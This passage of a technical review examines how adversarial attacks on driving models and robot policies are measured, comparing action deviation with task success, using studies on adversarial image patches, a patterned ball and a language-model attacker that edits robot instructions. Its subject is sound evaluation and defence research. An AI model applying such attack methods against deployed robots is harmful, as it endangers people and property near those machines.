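A small D also does not mean that the policy is good. Zhang and colleagues construct a world with three states in which an attacker reduces the normally optimal policy's total reward to zero by making it mistake one state for another. A policy that acts at random in every state still earns some reward, because the attacker cannot affect it. They use the bound to justify a training penalty on changes in the action distribution, and report better robustness under attack on tasks with discrete and continuous actions. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses the same setting.

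Because D comes from the worst state, an evaluator cannot replace it with the average deviation over an episode. A single changed action may ruin the episode if it comes early. Suppose a delivery robot takes 100 actions, and an attack changes only the second one, which sends it down the wrong corridor. The policy then acts as it would without an attack, given what it now sees, but the parcel goes to the wrong room and the episode fails completely. The return is less likely to fall when most actions stay the same, but it still can.

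### Offline error and driving quality

Researchers first examined the link between action error and outcome in driving models that were not under attack. Codevilla and colleagues trained a varied set of models on 80 hours of driving by an automated expert in CARLA, a driving simulator. The models controlled the steering, while the expert supplied the throttle and brake. The offline test compared each model's steering with the expert's on recorded images. In the online test, each model drove 25 routes, and the researchers recorded the share of routes it completed, how much of the distance to the goal it covered, and how far it drove between infractions such as collisions. They used one combination of town and weather from the training data and one that was new to the models.

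The offline prediction error did not reliably indicate how well a model drove. Two models with the same error could drive very differently, and a model with a very low error could drive terribly.

Codevilla and colleagues found two ways to improve the match. One was to measure the error on images from cameras that faced 30 degrees to the left and right. These images resemble what a car sees after it has begun to turn off course, so they probably test whether the model steers back. The other was to replace the mean squared error with a measure closer to what matters on the road, which made the correlation with driving quality more than 60% better. They tried several, including these:

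- The cumulative speed-weighted error multiplies each signed steering error by the car's speed, adds up the results over a period and takes the size of the total.
- The quantized classification error counts the frames on which the model and the expert fall into different steering classes (left, straight or right).
- The thresholded relative error counts the frames on which the error is at least a fixed fraction of the expert's steering angle.

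The first measure, cumulative error, distinguishes steering errors that alternate in direction from a consistent bias. Suppose two models drive at 10 metres per second for ten frames. One has steering errors that alternate between 0.1 and −0.1, and the other has an error of 0.1 in every frame. Their mean squared errors are identical and neither exceeds a threshold of 0.3, but the cumulative error is 0 for the first model and 10 for the second.

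The thresholded relative error is stricter on straight roads than in bends. With a fraction of one half, a prediction counts as wrong if it is off by 0.2 when the expert steers at 0.4, but by only 0.01 when the expert steers at 0.02. Codevilla and colleagues reasoned that small discrepancies matter less when the steering angle is large. Near zero, the rule has the same weakness as measuring a change as a percentage of the clean action. As they describe it, even a perfect prediction counts as an error when the expert's angle is exactly 0, because an error of 0 is "at least" half of 0.

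These results compare different models with an expert, whereas attack evaluations usually compare different attacks on one model. Using one model removes some of the reasons open-loop scores may not match outcomes, such as differences in how well models recover. The study is therefore a reason for caution about open-loop scores, but it does not estimate how badly they predict an attack's effect.

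A low open-loop success rate is weak evidence that an attack is harmless, because offline tests can miss dangerous cases. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) examined whether large offline errors in networks that steer a car always lead to safety violations on the road, using simulator-generated data for the comparison. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, also studied steering networks and found that online testing exposed many safety violations that offline testing missed. Accumulated error would explain such misses, since a steering error too small to stand out on a recorded image can still take the car out of its lane if it persists.

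### Action deviation and task success under attack

*PASA-KV* tests the link more directly, because it keeps the policy fixed and varies the attack. The policy is one trained copy of FastWAM, tested on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks. Each attack places a patch in a camera image. Without a patch, the policy completed 92.4% of 500 episodes.

The first comparison covers six attacks that the paper adapted from earlier work, which left the success rate between 53.0% and 90.8%. The paper measured each attack's deviation on ten fixed inputs and compared it with the success rate over 500 episodes. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was −0.956. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the attacks, was −0.714. In 3 of the 15 pairs, the attack with the larger deviation left the higher success rate.

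The Pearson correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because one attack left a success rate of 53.0% while the other five left rates between 71.4% and 90.8%, and a single distant point can produce a strong correlation. With only six attacks, a random ordering would give a rank correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 14% of the time. But the reversed pairs may also be weak evidence. Two of the attacks left success rates of 81.0% and 81.2%, a difference of one episode in 500, so their order is due to chance.

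The second comparison is larger and better controlled. The paper trained 30 patches with the same method and the same number of updates, each aimed at a different layer of the network. It measured their deviations on four fixed inputs and their success rates over 200 episodes. The Pearson correlation was −0.912 and the rank correlation −0.880. Sorting the published values into three groups shows where this strong relationship comes from:

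| Deviation | Patches | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 12 | 81.5% | 92.5% | 89.8% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 7 | 34.0% | 92.0% | 63.4% |
| Above 1.5 | 11 | 0% | 45.0% | 14.0% |

The robot worked almost normally when the deviation was small and failed most of the time when it was large. Among the seven patches in the middle group, deviation and success rate were almost uncorrelated (Pearson r = 0.02). One patch with a deviation of 0.70 cut the success rate to 35%, while another with 0.92 left it at 88%. Seven patches is a small sample, and a narrow range weakens any correlation, but this is the range where an evaluator would most need a threshold to work.

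The deviations here are Euclidean norms over a chunk of 32 actions with seven values each. Dividing by √224 gives the root-mean-square deviation per value, which is 0.10 for a norm of 1.5 and 0.24 for the strongest patch. If the values are normalized actions between −1 and 1, none of the 30 patches reached 0.3 by this measure. By the threshold of 0.3 that Deng and colleagues used for steering, these attacks would seem weak, although three of them stopped the robot from completing any episodes.

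The sample limits how far these figures generalize. The four inputs for the 30 patches come from two of the ten tasks, at frames 0 and 10, so they may poorly represent the moment when the gripper closes. That could explain some of the scatter in the middle group. The measurements also cover only one copy of one policy. The same method had a much weaker effect on two other policies, where success rates stayed at or above 87.2%, so their results contain little variation that a deviation could predict.

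A deviation can also depend on how the evaluator sets up the fixed inputs. In the paper's tests of LingBot-VA, one of these other policies, the same patch caused a deviation of 0.26 at the shortest history length, 1.04 at the next and 0.53 at a longer one. An evaluator who tested only the shortest history would have measured a quarter of the largest of these deviations.

Even so, measuring changes in the action is better than measuring changes inside the network. In a related test on FastWAM's 30 layers, the strength of the attack had correlations of only 0.316 and 0.528 with how much a patch changed two kinds of internal representation.

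### One-time and persistent exposure

*PASA-KV* also compares a patch that appears once with one that stays. For each of the ten tasks, the paper ran three episodes from the same starting state: one without a patch, one with a patch only at the first prediction, and one with a patch at every prediction. It then measured two deviations. The local deviation is the difference between the policy's action and the action it would take in the same state without the patch. The trajectory deviation is the difference between the policy's action and the action at the same point in the separate clean episode.

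After the one-time patch disappeared, the local deviation fell back to its normal level, so the policy had recovered. The trajectory deviation did not return to normal, because the robot was now in a different place and saw different images. The persistent patch increased the trajectory deviation further.

An open-loop score taken after the first prediction would therefore show no effect, even though the episode had changed. But a lasting difference between two episodes does not necessarily mean lasting damage, because a harmless change of route or timing also raises the trajectory deviation. Each condition had only one episode per task, too few to estimate how often a one-time patch makes the task fail.

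### Scoring the outcome itself

The deviation predicts the outcome only roughly, so an evaluator who wants to claim that an attack does harm has to measure the outcome. One option is the lost return, which is the policy's return without the attack minus its return with the attack. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* calls this the robustness gap when the attacker is the strongest possible. Lost return gives partial credit to attacks that do some harm, but it depends on the reward design. If a robot earns 1 point per metre and loses 10 per collision, a loss of 20 points could mean two collisions or 20 metres not travelled.

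Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, use three other outcomes: task failure, extra steps, and more violations such as collisions and excessive force. They trained a separate attacker for each outcome. Each attacker is a language model that makes small edits to the robot's written instruction and leaves the camera image alone. They tested all three on six robot policies, with 60 episodes per policy.

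| Policy | Drop in task success | Length of action sequence | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 26.7 points | 1.58 times | 1.17 times |
| π0.5 | 16.7 points | 1.38 times | 1.27 times |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 15.0 points | 2.07 times | 1.21 times |
| X-VLA | 20.0 points | 1.26 times | 1.31 times |
| InternVLA-M1 | 20.0 points | 1.45 times | 1.31 times |
| DeepThinkVLA | 25.0 points | 1.55 times | 1.76 times |
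| Average | 20.6 points | 1.55 times | 1.33 times |

The ranking of the policies depends on which outcome is measured. GR00T-N1.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest increase in length, and π0 had the largest drop in success but the smallest increase in violations. The columns come from separately trained attackers, so the three values in a row do not describe the same episodes.

A longer action sequence can be another sign of failure rather than a separate harm, because a failing robot often keeps trying until its time runs out. Suppose successful episodes take 180 steps and failed ones run to a limit of 500. If the failure rate rises from 5% to 25%, the average length rises by a third, from 196 to 260 steps, even though successful episodes still take 180. The evaluator can separate the two effects by comparing lengths only for episodes that succeed both with and without the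 attack.

The violation count also needs careful interpretation. Without an attack, the policies averaged 618 violations and 184 actions per episode, more than three violations per action, so most of the violations were probably minor. An average can also hide opposite effects. On the LIBERO-Spatial group of tasks, the attacker meant to increase violations reduced them from 551 to 326 per episode for π0 and from 476 to 130 for InternVLA-M1. With only 15 episodes per policy in each group, a few unusual episodes could produce changes this large. A single episode changes a policy's task success rate in a group by 6.7 percentage points.

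If an attack edits the instruction in a way that changes its meaning, a robot that correctly follows the new instruction is still counted as failing the original task. The average drop was 8.9 points on two of the four groups of tasks and 48.9 points on LIBERO-Goal. Checking whether the edited instruction still describes the original task would distinguish robots that were confused by the edit from robots that followed it.

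*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* reports trajectory deviation as well as task success. Its attack places a patterned ball, 3 centimetres in radius, in the robot's workspace. To compare tasks, the paper divides the arm's average distance from its clean position by the "total trajectory length", which its formula defines as the straight-line distance between the first and last positions of the clean run. A task that ends close to where it began therefore gets a high score for a small deviation. The two bottle-shaking tasks, which may be of this kind, have some of the highest scores. The paper also doesn't report how far two clean runs deviate from each other, although both of its policies generate actions from random noise.

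The paper trained several versions of the ball, each with a different combination of aims. These are the results for the policy RDT on uncluttered scenes:

| Aims in training | Drop in task success | Trajectory deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All aims | 32.3 points | 0.19 |
| All except task failure | 18.6 points | 0.18 |
| Task failure only | 14.8 points | 0.08 |
| Trajectory deviation only | 11.4 points | 0.16 |

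Removing task failure from the attack's training objectives hardly changed how far the arm strayed, but it reduced the drop in success by more than 40%. The ball trained only for trajectory deviation moved the arm twice as far off its path as the ball trained only for task failure, yet it caused fewer failures. The same happened with the other policy and in cluttered scenes. Average deviation over the whole path does not show whether the arm strayed in empty space or at the grasp, where errors matter most.

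### The failure rate and the effect of the attack

The task failure rate includes episodes that would have failed without an attack. In *PASA-KV*, LingBot-VA failed 5.8% of its episodes under one attack and 7.6% without an attack, so the test detected no harmful effect from that attack.

The ball experiments show how much the choice of score matters. The success rates below are averages over the 13 tasks in the paper's results.

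| Policy and scene | Clean success | Success with ball | Failure rate with ball | Drop | Drop as a share of clean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, uncluttered | 59.5% | 27.2% | 72.8% | 32.3 points | 54% |
| RDT, cluttered | 33.2% | 2.0% | 98.0% | 31.2 points | 94% |
| π0, uncluttered | 76.7% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 39.9 points | 52% |
| π0, cluttered | 35.7% | 1.8% | 98.2% | 33.8 points | 95% |

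The attack on π0 is far more damaging in cluttered scenes when measured by failure rate, but more damaging in uncluttered scenes when measured by the drop in success rate. The drop cannot exceed the clean success rate, which was low in cluttered scenes. On one cluttered task, π0 completed 6% of its clean episodes and none with the ball, so the failure rate under attack was 100% even though the success rate fell by only 6 percentage points.

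Dividing the drop by the clean success rate corrects for this, but even that figure is not quite the share of successful episodes that the attack ruined. Suppose success falls from 80% to 50%. The failure rate is 50% and the drop is 30 points. Some episodes that failed before may now succeed, and each of them hides one newly failed episode in the totals. Let b be the share of all episodes that go from success to failure and c the share that go from failure to success:

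b − c = 30%

Only 20% of the episodes failed without the attack, so the share that went from failure to success under attack (c) lies between 0% and 20%, and the share that went from success to failure (b) lies between 30% and 50%. Of the 80% that succeeded without the attack, between 37.5% and 62.5% failed with it. Narrowing this range requires more than the two success rates.

The same calculation applies to the results of Wu and colleagues. They define the attack success rate as the drop in the policy's success rate, in percentage points, but during training they reward the attacker for each episode that succeeds with the original instruction and fails with the edited one. π0 completed 55 of its 60 episodes without the attack and 39 with it. That is a drop of 16 episodes, but between 16 and 21 may have gone from success to failure, which is 29% to 38% of the 55.

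To find the actual figure, the evaluator has to run each episode with and without the attack from the same starting state and report four counts: episodes that succeed both times, fail both times, switch from success to failure under attack, and switch from failure to success. These counts also determine the uncertainty in the measured drop in success rate. With 200 pairs and a 30-point drop, the standard error is 3.2 points if no episode switches from failure to success, and 5.5 points if 20% do.

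Even when an evaluator compares clean and attacked runs of the same episode, the outcome can change by chance. If a policy has an 80% chance of success on every run, 20% of the episodes that succeed once will fail on a second clean run. An evaluator who attacks only the episodes that succeeded would attribute such chance failures to the attack. The evaluator can run those episodes clean a second time and compare the failure rate with the rate under attack.

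### Near misses

Task failure is a pass/fail score, so, like a threshold on the action, it ignores differences between results that get the same score. A robot succeeds whether it sets a bowl down in the middle of a shelf or a centimetre from the edge. If an attack often leaves the bowl that close to the edge, it could cause failures on a slightly narrower shelf.

The task failure rate also stops rising once every episode fails. Three of the 30 patches in *PASA-KV* reduced FastWAM's success rate to 0%, although their deviations ranged from 2.10 to 3.66. If a defence cut the largest of these deviations by a third, the robot might still fail every time, and the task failure rate would not reflect the improvement.

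A continuous measure of the outcome avoids both problems. For a car it could be the smallest distance to the lane line, and for a robot arm the smallest clearance from an obstacle or the final distance between the object and its target. Codevilla and colleagues measured the fraction of the distance to the goal that the car covered, which is negative if the car ends up further away than it started. The evaluator can plot a success curve for these distances, as for deviations, and a second curve for episodes without an attack.
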